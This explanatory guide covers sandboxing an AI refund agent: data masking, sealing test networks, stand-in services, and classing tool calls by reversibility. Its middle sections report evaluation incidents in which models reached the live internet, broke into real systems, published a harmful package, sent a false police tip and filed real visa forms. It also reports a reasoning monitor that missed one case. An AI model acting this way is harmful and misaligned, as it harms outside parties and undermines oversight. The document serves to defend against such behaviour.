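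When a remote database offers no snapshots, Guo and colleagues put a proxy, an intermediary program, between the agent and the database. Before each change, the proxy saves the old values of the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows the change touched. It can then undo the changes in reverse order by restoring the old values. It blocks any request that it cannot undo.

Planarian added 1% to the time for nine system administration tasks, less than 3% for 16 software-building tasks and 3% for 50 database tasks. Saving everything in full each time added 20% for the first set and 59% for the second. Guo and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded sessions, including the pauses while the language model generated its next request. Planarian does much of its saving during those pauses, so a faster model would leave less time to save without delaying the task.

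A branch is safer for rehearsal than the undo method, because with undo the agent's changes take effect in the remote database until Planarian reverses them. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else is changing the same data. In a live shop, a warehouse worker could pack an order using an address that the agent was only trying out. The agent also cannot explore two alternatives at once through the proxy, so Planarian blocks a second, parallel sandbox from using it. If the database offers branches, as Neon and Dolt do, Planarian can use those instead.

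### Masked copies or synthetic data?

A rehearsal tests the refund agent only on the records it includes, so clean, typical orders will not show whether the agent can handle difficult ones. For example, a customer might have two accounts under different spellings of her name and have already received a partial refund on each, while a clerk has typed her mother's phone number into the customer note. An agent could easily refund her twice.

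A masked copy keeps most of this, including the two accounts, the partial refunds and their dates, because it starts from the real records and replaces only the identifying details. But masking can remove the flaws in the data that the retailer wants to test the agent on. If the masking program replaces the two spellings with unrelated names, the accounts no longer look like duplicates. If it replaces every badly formatted phone number with a tidy one, the agent is never tested on a bad number. The program also has to replace each value the same way everywhere, or records that belong together will no longer match.

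Synthetic data consists of invented records. A programmer can write rules to generate them, or a statistical model can learn the patterns of the real data and generate similar records. Rules produce only the cases that somebody thought of. A model tends to reproduce common patterns better than rare ones, so it may well omit unusual cases, such as a person with two accounts.

*Using Personal Data In Test Safely*, a Ministry of Testing article for software testers, argues that production data is always the best test data because it contains every combination now in use. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but it seems sound for existing cases. Production data cannot contain a problem that has not happened yet, so the retailer could use a masked copy for variety and add invented records for problems it fears but has not yet had.

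The details that make a copy realistic can also expose customers. In a masked copy, the mother's phone number stays in the customer note unless the masking program also searches free text. An unusual history can identify a customer without a name, for instance if only one person on a small island ordered 14 kettles. Rare records like this are the most useful for a rehearsal and the easiest to trace to someone. If the retailer keeps a list that links invented names to real ones, anyone who gets it can reverse the masking. Records written from rules describe no real person, but a model trained on real records may repeat some of them almost exactly.

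Using an agent adds another way for personal data to leave the company, because the language model that reads the tool results often runs on another company's computers. In that case, an unmasked record leaves the sandbox as soon as the agent reads it, even if the sandbox never contacts a customer.

### What data-protection rules allow

Unmasked test copies have caused breaches. *Testing systems with real data leads to breach*, from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, explains that testers like real data because it is readily available, varied and plentiful. It gives the example of Kiddicare, a British retailer of baby goods, whose test website exposed the personal information of 794,000 people.

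EU law does not forbid such copies outright. The main case is the EU Court of Justice's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 a well-meaning hacker told Digi that he had accessed the data of about 322,000 people, and sent a line from the test database as proof. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000). According to *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the regulator found that the failure to delete the copy had directly allowed the breach.

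The CJEU considered making the copy separately from keeping it. A company may copy customer data to test and correct its systems if this is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. The court saw a close link between the two purposes in Digi's case, because errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service that customers had paid for. But a company may not keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections require, and the court held that this applied even though Digi said it had kept the copy by oversight. A retailer could argue that rehearsing refunds is just as closely linked to its contracts with customers. But the judgment did not concern AI agents, and the argument would be weaker for an agent that writes advertisements.

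British guidance varies in strictness. *Processing data in the Sandbox*, from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, allows firms to test with live or dummy data. The "Sandbox" is a programme in which the regulator works with firms on new products, and it provides no computers. The Ministry of Justice's *Using Live Data for Testing purposes* bans live data from tests of the ministry's own systems by default. An exception requires a business case, approved by the ministry's head of information security among others, and a formal assessment of the risks to the people in the data. The ministry wants test data to resemble operational data as closely as possible, but notes that the data need not be real. It recommends using synthetic data, or removing or obscuring sensitive fields such as email addresses, bank details and phone numbers.

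The Ministry of Justice also requires staff to log each copy and erase test data as soon as the tests are over. With copy-on-write, deleting a branch may not erase its data. In the BranchBench tests, Ang and colleagues found that Dolt kept the full history of deleted branches, while Neon reclaimed the space. In Git4Data, a named snapshot preserves all the data it refers to until someone deletes the snapshot. If the retailer discovers that its masking program missed the customer notes, it has to remove the masked copy, the snapshots and any backups of them, as well as the 40 branches.

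## Why must a sandbox not be connected to real third parties?

Resetting a sandbox restores only what the sandbox contains. When the retailer deletes a database branch after a rehearsal, this also removes the refund agent's changes to orders and customer notes, but any email the agent sent stays in the customer's inbox. Deleting the branch also does not recall a courier, recover a payment or withdraw a form from a tax office.

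The reset can add to the confusion. Suppose a rehearsal uses the live payment key and refunds $60 for the cracked kettle. The payment company keeps a record of the refund, but the retailer's database shows it only in the branch, which the script then deletes. In the live database, order 1042 still looks unrefunded, and a clerk who opens it the next morning may well send the customer a $60 voucher. Teams also run rehearsals many times, so the customer could receive the same apology 40 times.

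Third parties never agreed to take part in the test. The retailer can risk its own copied data, but a courier's driver cannot tell a test request from a genuine one, and loses time if they set out to collect a parcel that does not exist.

An agent also has less reason to hesitate before emailing a stranger if its instructions describe everything around it as a simulation. This is harmless when the description is true, but in 2026 Anthropic found several tests in which it was false.

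### A test environment with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, the model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

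The tests simulate break-ins in which the model has to find a secret piece of text on a made-up company's computers. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the environment. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company noticed the open connection until the review in July, although the first of the three incidents happened in April.

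In one test, the made-up company shared its name with a real company's website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it went to the real site instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, the model uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The third incident involved an unrelated company's web application.

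Even if Irregular had wiped its test machines within minutes, the package would still have run on those 15 systems. The affected organisations could not have repaired the damage either. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three, and neither had detected anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that figure doesn't apply to a refund desk, because these models were told to break into something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. The network mistake is more relevant. Two specialist companies thought the environment was sealed, and neither had checked carefully enough to find that it wasn't. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, OpenAI reported a similar accident days later. Its models had internet access by mistake in one of Irregular's tests, and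 they too broke into a real website that shared a made-up company's name.

### Was the network at fault, or the model?

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the people who set up the tests made the error, and the models acted more or less reasonably on false information.

Anthropic partly changed its mind on 9 September. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first review had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In its September assessment, Anthropic described two faults in the models themselves. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.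 Anthropic also wrote that it should have been slower to infer the models' beliefs from what they wrote about them.

Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5's PyPI run from various points and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single results from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the history, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the results came from a real system. The signs were therefore clear enough to recognize, but the model discounted them in the middle of its task.

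Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the company with the shared name, made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

The July and September assessments are compatible. A sealed network would have protected every outsider however badly the models reasoned, and Anthropic still thinks so. But the September findings make it harder to rely on an agent to notice an open connection and stop. The research model in the third incident stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Newer models do better but are still not safe. In a simulated copy of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time.

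The wording of the instructions matters too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still works as an instruction if somebody misconfigures the network, whereas the second becomes false, and the model then has grounds to treat whatever it finds online as part of the simulation.

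It is less clear that agents grow careless whenever they know they are in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar production situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted its results in opposite directions. On this evidence, a bare label such as "this is a rehearsal" probably does little harm, but a refund agent that thought the rehearsal was testing its speed might issue refunds that it would otherwise have queried.

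### When testers open the connection on purpose

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access during cybersecurity tests and did not tell them to avoid using it. Axios reported that the Institute counted 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The Institute traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they are not independent failures. It had to work with GitHub to remove what the models had left there and notify the users the models had contacted. It is now building controls on when agents can get online during these tests.

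Those models also had instructions to attack something. Some cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) are closer to office work, because the models only filled in web forms.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was told on 18 July to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) quotes what the model wrote, although it had seen nobody: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it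 had never reached them.

Agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. Stan, who took this from the New York Times, added that none went any further. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, dated the applications to May and August and wrote that practice environments had failed to load. The other reports do not give that cause, but it fits Anthropic's observation in August that agents often look for another way to finish when a test's target is offline. If Cross is right, the tests did include practice environments, and the agents turned to the real form when these failed.

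Anthropic described the impact of its October cases as minimal, which seems fair for a tip marked as spam and applications that nobody processed. But the impact depended partly on how the outsiders handled what they received. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the number of transcripts it had reviewed, so nobody can calculate an incident rate. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring catches such behaviour reliably. The new tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

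### How a copied business system stays connected

The refund agent's work does not involve browsing random web pages. Its copied systems can still contact outsiders, because the live ones do so all day and the copy inherits the means. Four kinds of connection are common:

- The settings contain keys. A copied settings file includes the live keys for the payment company and the email company, so the copy can use both services as soon as it starts.
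- The software has a list of webhooks, which are web addresses to which it sends a message automatically when something happens. The retailer might notify a warehouse firm this way whenever somebody cancels an order. If the agent cancels order 1042 in a rehearsal, the copied software sends the usual notice to the usual address, and the warehouse takes a real parcel off a real van.
- Customers' email addresses work from a copy as well as they do from the original. Masking helps only if the invented addresses belong to nobody. A made-up name at a popular mail provider is quite likely to be someone's actual address. It is safer to use a domain such as example.com, which internet standards reserve for examples.
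- Scheduled jobs run at set times without anyone starting them. One might email every customer whose refund is late. If 40 copied systems stay on overnight, each with this job and a working mail connection, a customer could get 41 reminders, including the genuine one.

Webhooks and scheduled jobs are easy to overlook because the agent does nothing that looks like contacting an outsider. In the warehouse example, the agent only edits an order in a copied database. The retailer's own software then sends the message to the warehouse, so the message does not appear in the log of the agent's tool calls, and removing the agent's email tool would not stop it.

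Test messages from a third party can also reach production. If a payment company's test service reports a completed refund to the retailer's production webhook, the live system might mark an order as refunded although the customer has received nothing.

### Closing the connections

Anthropic's August guidance starts from a sandbox whose only internet access is the connection to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, and testers verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic wrote the guidance for organisations that run cybersecurity tests, and it has also set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

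The retailer could use the same default, then allow the few addresses that a rehearsal needs. If a colleague later adds a new courier to the live system, rehearsals will fail with an error until somebody decides how to handle the courier. A list of forbidden addresses would let messages to the new courier through.

Network rules alone are not enough. The payment company Stripe receives test and live requests at the same internet address and tells them apart only by the key, so the retailer has to keep live keys out of the sandbox. Searching the copy for keys and deleting them is risky, because the search may miss one in an unexpected file, like the token that the agent found at PocketOS. It is safer to start with empty settings and add only test keys. The script can treat webhooks and scheduled jobs the same way, clearing both lists before the copied software starts and then switching on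 only the one or two that the rehearsal covers.

A script can quickly check the sandbox before each run. From inside the sandbox, it tries to open an outside web page and sends an email to a mailbox that the retailer owns. If the page loads or the email arrives, the script cancels the rehearsal. It also cancels if it finds a live payment key, which it can recognize with Stripe because the first few letters of a secret key show whether it is for test or live use. Anthropic acknowledged in July that carefully checking every route to the internet would have helped reveal its own problem sooner.

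Monitoring can serve as a second layer. In August Anthropic described a program that evaluates a model's actions before they run. If the model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gets online, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But Anthropic found that a different kind of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the PyPI case because the reasoning contained such a persuasive argument that everything was simulated. A network block avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

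### Stand-ins for payments, workplace software and email

If every outside service were blocked, the refund tool would return an error and the rehearsal would stop at the first refund. The agent might also look for a way around the error, as the visa agents may have done. The retailer therefore needs stand-in services that answer in place of the real ones.

Stripe provides its own sandboxes, which accept largely the same requests as the live service. Each sandbox has its own keys and records, and testers pay with test card numbers that Stripe publishes, so no bank is involved and no money moves. Because the records are separate, the real payment for order 1042 does not exist in the sandbox, and an attempt to refund it there fails. Before the rehearsal, a script has to create a matching $60 test payment and put its reference number into the branch.

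Stripe's documentation describes the limits of its sandbox. With most test cards, a refund succeeds at once, but a real refund can stay pending, or appear to succeed and then fail. Stripe offers special card numbers that imitate both cases. If someone thinks to use them, the retailer can check whether the agent tells a customer that the money has arrived when it hasn't. The sandbox also allows fewer requests per second than the live service, and Stripe discourages customers from using it for load testing.

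Other services may have no test mode, or one that leaves out too much. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling staff access to computer systems, has a team that uses agents to write its software. To give the agents something to test against, the team built clones of services that StrongDM's products work with, including Okta, which manages logins, the task tracker Jira, the chat program Slack, and Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. The team starts each clone from the service's interface contract, which describes the requests the service accepts and what it returns, then compares the clone's behaviour with the live service's and corrects the differences. StrongDM reports that it can run thousands of test scenarios an hour this way without usage charges or the risk that a real service will flag the traffic as abuse. The team can also imitate failures that would be too dangerous to cause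 in the live service.

This is the company's own account of its method, but comparing the clone with the live service is clearly worth the trouble. A contract might give the error message for sending too many chat messages but not the limit, so anyone building a clone from the contract alone would have to guess it. Services also change, so a clone that was accurate in March may be wrong by June. A small retailer that books a courier twice a day might find it cheaper to write a stand-in that accepts a booking and returns an invented tracking number.

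Email is the easiest to replace. A mail catcher, such as the free program Mailpit, accepts outgoing messages like a mail server but shows them on a web page instead of delivering them. The agent gets the usual confirmation, and a supervisor can read all 40 apologies without any reaching a customer. If the rehearsal depends on a customer's reply, a script or another language model has to write it, as other models did for the coworkers in CoworkerBench.

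Some teams record a real service's responses once and replay them in later tests. This works for ordinary programs, which tend to send the same requests on every run. But an agent may word a search differently or look up another order first, and the recording will have no response to that request.

### What stand-ins leave out

Real services have quirks that no clone reproduces, so an agent may do well against stand-ins and then fail on the live service. Some testers have left connections open for this reason. A person familiar with the Irregular tests told Axios that the internet access was meant to give a realistic picture of what the models could do, and that the companies had not fully agreed on how to run such tests. This lack of agreement may be the misunderstanding Anthropic referred to. Rijo reported that Anthropic had also allowed internet access in some evaluations to grade Claude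 on real-world tasks. Anthropic has stopped doing so for now.

How much a rehearsal loses by using stand-ins for outside services depends on what makes the task difficult. For the refund agent, much of the difficulty comes from the retailer's own records, such as the customer with two accounts and two partial refunds, and a good masked copy preserves those cases. Stand-ins are better than live services for some tests. For example, the right test card makes a payment fail every time, so a tester can see how the agent copes without waiting for a live payment company to fail.

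Developers can learn some things about a service only by testing the live version, but they can do so without involving the agent. For example, the retailer might want to know whether its email company rejects attachments over a certain size. A developer can send one test message to a mailbox that the retailer owns and correct the stand-in to match the result. The developer knows beforehand what the request will do, who will receive it and how many times it will run.

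Even a controlled check against a real third party has to follow that party's rules. Stripe forbids testing in live mode with real card details, so the retailer could not test refunds by charging a dollar to its director's card and refunding it. It could instead compare the sandbox with its records of genuine refunds.

An agent that explores a live service by itself cannot be controlled this way, because nobody has written its requests in advance or knows how many there will be or who will receive them. The Philadelphia tip came from a task of this kind, in which the model chose what to do on each page. Restricting the agent to look-ups would have prevented the tip, but look-ups can also affect outsiders. In one of the October cases, according to Rijo, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. A search also sends its terms to whoever runs the service, and if they include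 a customer's name, the retailer cannot take it back.

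## How can an agent's actions be classed by their side effects?

The simplest scheme divides tool calls into reads and writes. It is easy to apply, but it groups very different actions together. For example, the refund agent performs a write both when it edits a customer note and when it emails the customer. Only the retailer's staff see the note, and anyone who kept the old text can restore it. The email leaves the company, and the customer may read it within seconds. If the retailer allows all writes, the agent can send anything to anyone, but if it requires approval for all writes, a supervisor has to check every changed note.

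Reads also differ in their side effects, since a search can send a customer's name to an outside service. A more useful scheme would classify calls by what they change, who outside the company learns of them, and whether anyone can reverse them.

### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared technical standard. A program called a server offers the tools, and the host, which is the application the user works in, forwards the agent's calls to the server. Since March 2025, a server's developer has been able to attach four hints to each tool. The Model Context Protocol (2025) schema defines them roughly as follows:

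| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite something, not just add to it | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments changes nothing further | False |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside people or systems | True |

The host should assume that a tool with no hints changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outsiders.

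Even when the hints are correct, a host that checks only one of them can require approval for the wrong calls. The refund agent's note tool is destructive in this sense because new text replaces the old, while its email tool is not, because it only adds a message. If the host required approval only for destructive calls, the agent would need approval to correct a typo in a note but not to email every customer.

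Nobody checks whether the hints are true. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post from March points out that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. An honest developer can make a mistake, or change what a tool does and forget to update its hints. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the July specification, therefore requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A retailer has good reason to believe the hints on a server it wrote itself, but with a downloaded server it has only the developer's claim that a tool is read-only.

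Many tools have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%) had none. Developers seem to decide for a whole server at once, since 72 servers had hints on every tool and 122 had them on none. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found that hints were more common in a larger collection, where 74.0% of 98,291 tools had at least one. But one publisher supplied 45.0% of that collection, all with the same complete set of fields. Without that publisher, the share of tools with at least one hint was 52.8%.

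Hosts also make little use of the hints they receive. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the default behavior of 41 open-source hosts and agent-building kits. A destructive hint made no difference in 39 of them. Seven of those 39 prompt for approval even before ordinary calls, and the other 32 never do.

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if applications followed the cautious defaults and asked for approval before running any tool that lacked a hint that it was safe. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications. The share of pairs in which the tool could run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. However, the applications would also ask about far more harmless tools. Among tools that an automatic search had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs with an approval request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.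 A supervisor who receives that many requests about harmless calls may well stop reading them.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The MCP hints have a more basic gap, because none of them indicates whether anyone can undo a call. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, built their scheme around that question. They have one label for calls that change nothing and three for calls that do:

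- Idempotent calls leave the outside world as it was. Reading a file is one example.
- Reversible calls have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it again.
- Compensable calls have no exact inverse, but a later action can make the outcome acceptable. A traveller can cancel a booked ticket and pay a fee.
- Irreversible calls have no compensation, or only one that costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

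MCP counts a deletion as "idempotent" because deleting the same record twice has the same result as deleting it once. Zhai and colleagues use the word only for calls that change nothing, although their formula for it would also fit a deletion.

Their interest is in users who change their minds while an agent is working. They argue that the agent's ability to adapt depends on what it has already done, since better planning cannot unsend an email. To measure this, they define a reversibility ratio:

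*reversibility ratio = idempotent and reversible tools ÷ all tools available for the task*

For the refund agent, reading an order, drafting a reply and editing a note count as reversible, if the old note can be restored. Refunds, emails and deletions do not, so the ratio is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. Zhai and colleagues infer that in a run of 12 actions, at least six on average would be difficult or impossible to undo. This would follow if the agent used all its tools equally often, but a refund agent may well read ten orders for every refund it issues, so the ratio describes the agent's tools better than it predicts how many of its actions can be undone.

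*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) divides calls more finely, into five classes: those with an exact inverse, those that are reversible only while a certain condition holds, those that can be compensated for at a loss, those that permanently use something up, and those that affect an outside system. Each call gets a score from 0 to 1, and a series of calls gets the score of its worst step, so nine perfectly reversible edits followed by one email would score 0.

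The two schemes classify that email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. This is reasonable for an email that gave the wrong delivery date, but much less so for one that contained another customer's home address, because a correction can't undo the disclosure. A single label for the email tool has to cover both messages, so the stricter label is safer.

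### The five classes from R0 to R4

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) presents the most detailed scheme of this kind. The examples in the table come from the paper's list of classified tools.

| Class | Name | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent, within a stated boundary | A simple database query |
| R1 | Restorable | The old state is on record, the actor can write it back, and nobody outside the actor's control has observed the change | Saving a version of some code in git |
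| R2 | Compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent, at a limited cost that the actor can know | Creating a database table |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, passwords, availability or physical things also belong here | Closing a browser tab |
| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it beyond recovery, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | A database command that can change any record |

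A call with several effects takes the class of the worst one. The class covers only what the tool does when it works as intended.

An action belongs in R1 only if exact restoration is possible, and this has three conditions:

1. The complete earlier state is on record, either in a version history or in a copy that someone made before the call.
2. The actor can already write that state back without help from another person.
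3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A change log may meet the first condition but not the others. For example, if the refund agent's password lets it add notes but not restore old ones, an edit fails the second condition even if the log contains all of the old text.

The third condition excludes changes that look reversible from inside the company. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a company that sends a supplier an offer and then withdraws it. The company's records may be back to normal, but withdrawing the offer does not reverse what the supplier has already done in response.

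Waghmare and Sufi apply this condition less strictly to automatic notifications. A call whose purpose is to send content to outsiders is R4. If a notification is incidental to another change, they class the call by whether someone can reverse that change. They acknowledge that this leaves the boundary unclear. A cancelled order that automatically notifies the warehouse could count as restorable under this rule, so the retailer would do better to class it by what happens at the warehouse.

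#### When the class depends on the arguments

The same tool can be harmless or harmful depending on the arguments the agent gives it, as with the wrong database address in the Supabase case. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool a starting class based on the broadest effect it can have. Rules can then lower the class of calls with particular arguments. The classifier, an ordinary program without a language model, tries the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If none matches, or an argument is missing, the call stays in the tool's starting class.

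A lowering rule should match a narrow form that is known to be safe, rather than lower the class whenever it finds no dangerous words. A rule that lowered the class of every database command without the word "DELETE" would miss "TRUNCATE", which empties a whole table. Even a command that begins with "SELECT", the usual word for a read, can run a function that changes data. For the refund agent's email tool, a sound rule might lower the class only when the address exactly matches the supervisor's company mailbox.

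The classifier assigns unknown calls to R4, so it treats a new tool as irreversible until someone classes it. Hints can place an unclassed tool lower, but only when they come from a trusted server.

#### When the class depends on the session

Some calls become riskier as a task goes on. Suppose the retailer gave the refund agent a seventh tool, for fetching web pages. Fetching a page normally changes nothing, so the call would be R0. But after the agent has read an order, the web address it fetches might include the customer's name, which the call would send to the website. The March blog post makes a similar point about hints, which describe one tool at a time and so cannot show what several tools can do together.

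Waghmare and Sufi handle this with a session guard. Once the agent has read data in a session, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. This would change little for the refund agent with its original six tools, because its email tool is already R4.

### How far have the classes been tested?

With AI help, Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that classes 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It has 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that can change something (R1 to R4) are therefore in the highest class. These classes are draft judgments about tools and do not measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

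They then worked out what class each tool would get from its MCP hints alone, and could compare this with the registry's class for 481 tools. The two classes differed for 118 tools, though a mismatch does not show which one is wrong. The hints gave a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. All 13 comparable R2 tools were mismatched, because MCP has no hint for compensation. The most worrying mismatches are the ten tools that have read-only hints but are in R4 in the registry.

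#### The reviewer's ratings

To check the registry, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. For 139 of those, he approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

The 51% match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because Sufi is one of the scheme's two authors, he saw the AI's suggestions first, and some of those suggestions were wrong. The sample also contains every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. With the registry's actual mix of classes, the match rate would have been roughly 74%, but that figure wouldn't measure accuracy either.

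Sufi's ratings agreed with the registry on 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools, but on only one of 31 R1 tools. He rated 15 of the others R2, ten R3 and five R4. People who apply this scheme will probably agree about which actions are harmless and which are irreversible, but they are likely to disagree about which changes an agent can reverse by itself. A company needs to make that judgment before it lets an agent change anything without asking.

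#### The replay of recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also took 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and counted the calls that would have needed a person's approval under different rules. In 1,209 runs, the agent had an ordinary task. In the other 949, testers tried to mislead the agent, and it did what they wanted in 47. Waghmare and Sufi could link the harm to a particular action in 29 of those 47 runs.

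| Rule | Harmful actions caught, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard with the R0 to R4 classes | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard caught 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule, with nine more requests. All 11 depend on treating a web page fetch as a way for data to leave. When Waghmare and Sufi treated it as an ordinary read, the session guard caught 18 harmful actions, the same number as the read/write rule.

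The guard may still miss some harmful actions, even though it caught 29 out of 29. That figure leaves out the 18 harmful runs that could not be linked to a particular action. A rule that asked for approval of every call would also have caught all 29, but it would have made 8,761 requests in the ordinary runs. "Caught" means only that the guard would have asked for approval, which a busy supervisor might have given. The harmful runs came from deliberate attempts to mislead the agent, so they provide little evidence about honest mistakes at a refund desk.

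The ordinary runs include 456 customer-service tasks for a simulated retailer, the closest match to the refund agent. On these tasks, the session guard and the read/write rule each made 776 requests, and their counts matched in every run. The finer classes therefore did not reduce interruptions for this kind of work, though they could still help a supervisor see which requests deserve attention.

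#### Tests of undoing

In a separate set of small experiments, Waghmare and Sufi made changes and then tried to undo them. In one, an agent edited a file, and then someone else edited a different paragraph of it. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept that work in all four, but when both edits were on the same line, the method stopped and left the decision to a person.

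Databases had the same problem. Deleting a newly created table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but also destroyed a row that somebody had added to the table in the meantime. A check against the original state would have missed the loss. The three conditions for R1 do not cover changes made after the agent's, so anyone who uses them should add a fourth condition, that undoing the agent's change leaves everyone else's in place.

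Whether reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text depended on the browser and the type of text box. Text from a plain text box came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text from an editor with formatting was lost in all three. Saving code in git, which the registry places in R1, also had an exception. If the agent saved while it was merging two versions, the documented way to undo the save did not restore git's record of the unfinished merge. These cases show that a class based on a tool's name alone can be wrong, but they do not show how often undoing fails, because they are few and were chosen to test particular claims.

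### Classes for the refund agent's tools

The table applies the definitions to the refund agent's six tools on the retailer's live systems. It assumes the harness can delete drafts and write saved notes back for the agent.

| Tool | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | R0 | The call changes no record |
| Draft a reply | R1 | The harness can delete the draft, and the customer has not seen it |
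| Edit a customer note | R1, if the harness saves the old text first | The harness can put the old text back, and only staff see the note |
| Issue a refund | R3 | The retailer needs the customer's cooperation to get the money back |
| Send an email | R4 | Someone outside the company has received the content |
| Delete a customer record | R4, or R3 if staff have shown that they can restore it | Without a working backup, the record is gone |

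The class of the note edit depends most on preparation. If nobody saves the old text, the edit is R3 if somebody can recover the text from a backup and R4 if the text is lost, so the edit can end up in the same class as the email. Saving one paragraph of text beforehand lowers the edit to R1, but nothing the retailer could save would lower the email's class. Waghmare and Sufi allow the lower class only if the software confirms before the call that it has made the copy.

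The refund is the hardest action to class. R3 fits best, because recovering the money depends on a person whom the retailer does not control: the retailer can ask the customer to pay again, but the customer may refuse or not answer. One could also argue for R2, because the retailer can write off a known loss of $60. But Waghmare and Sufi's definition of R2 requires a further action that leads to an acceptable equivalent, and a write-off does not bring the money back. Zhai and colleagues would call the refund irreversible once the payment has settled.

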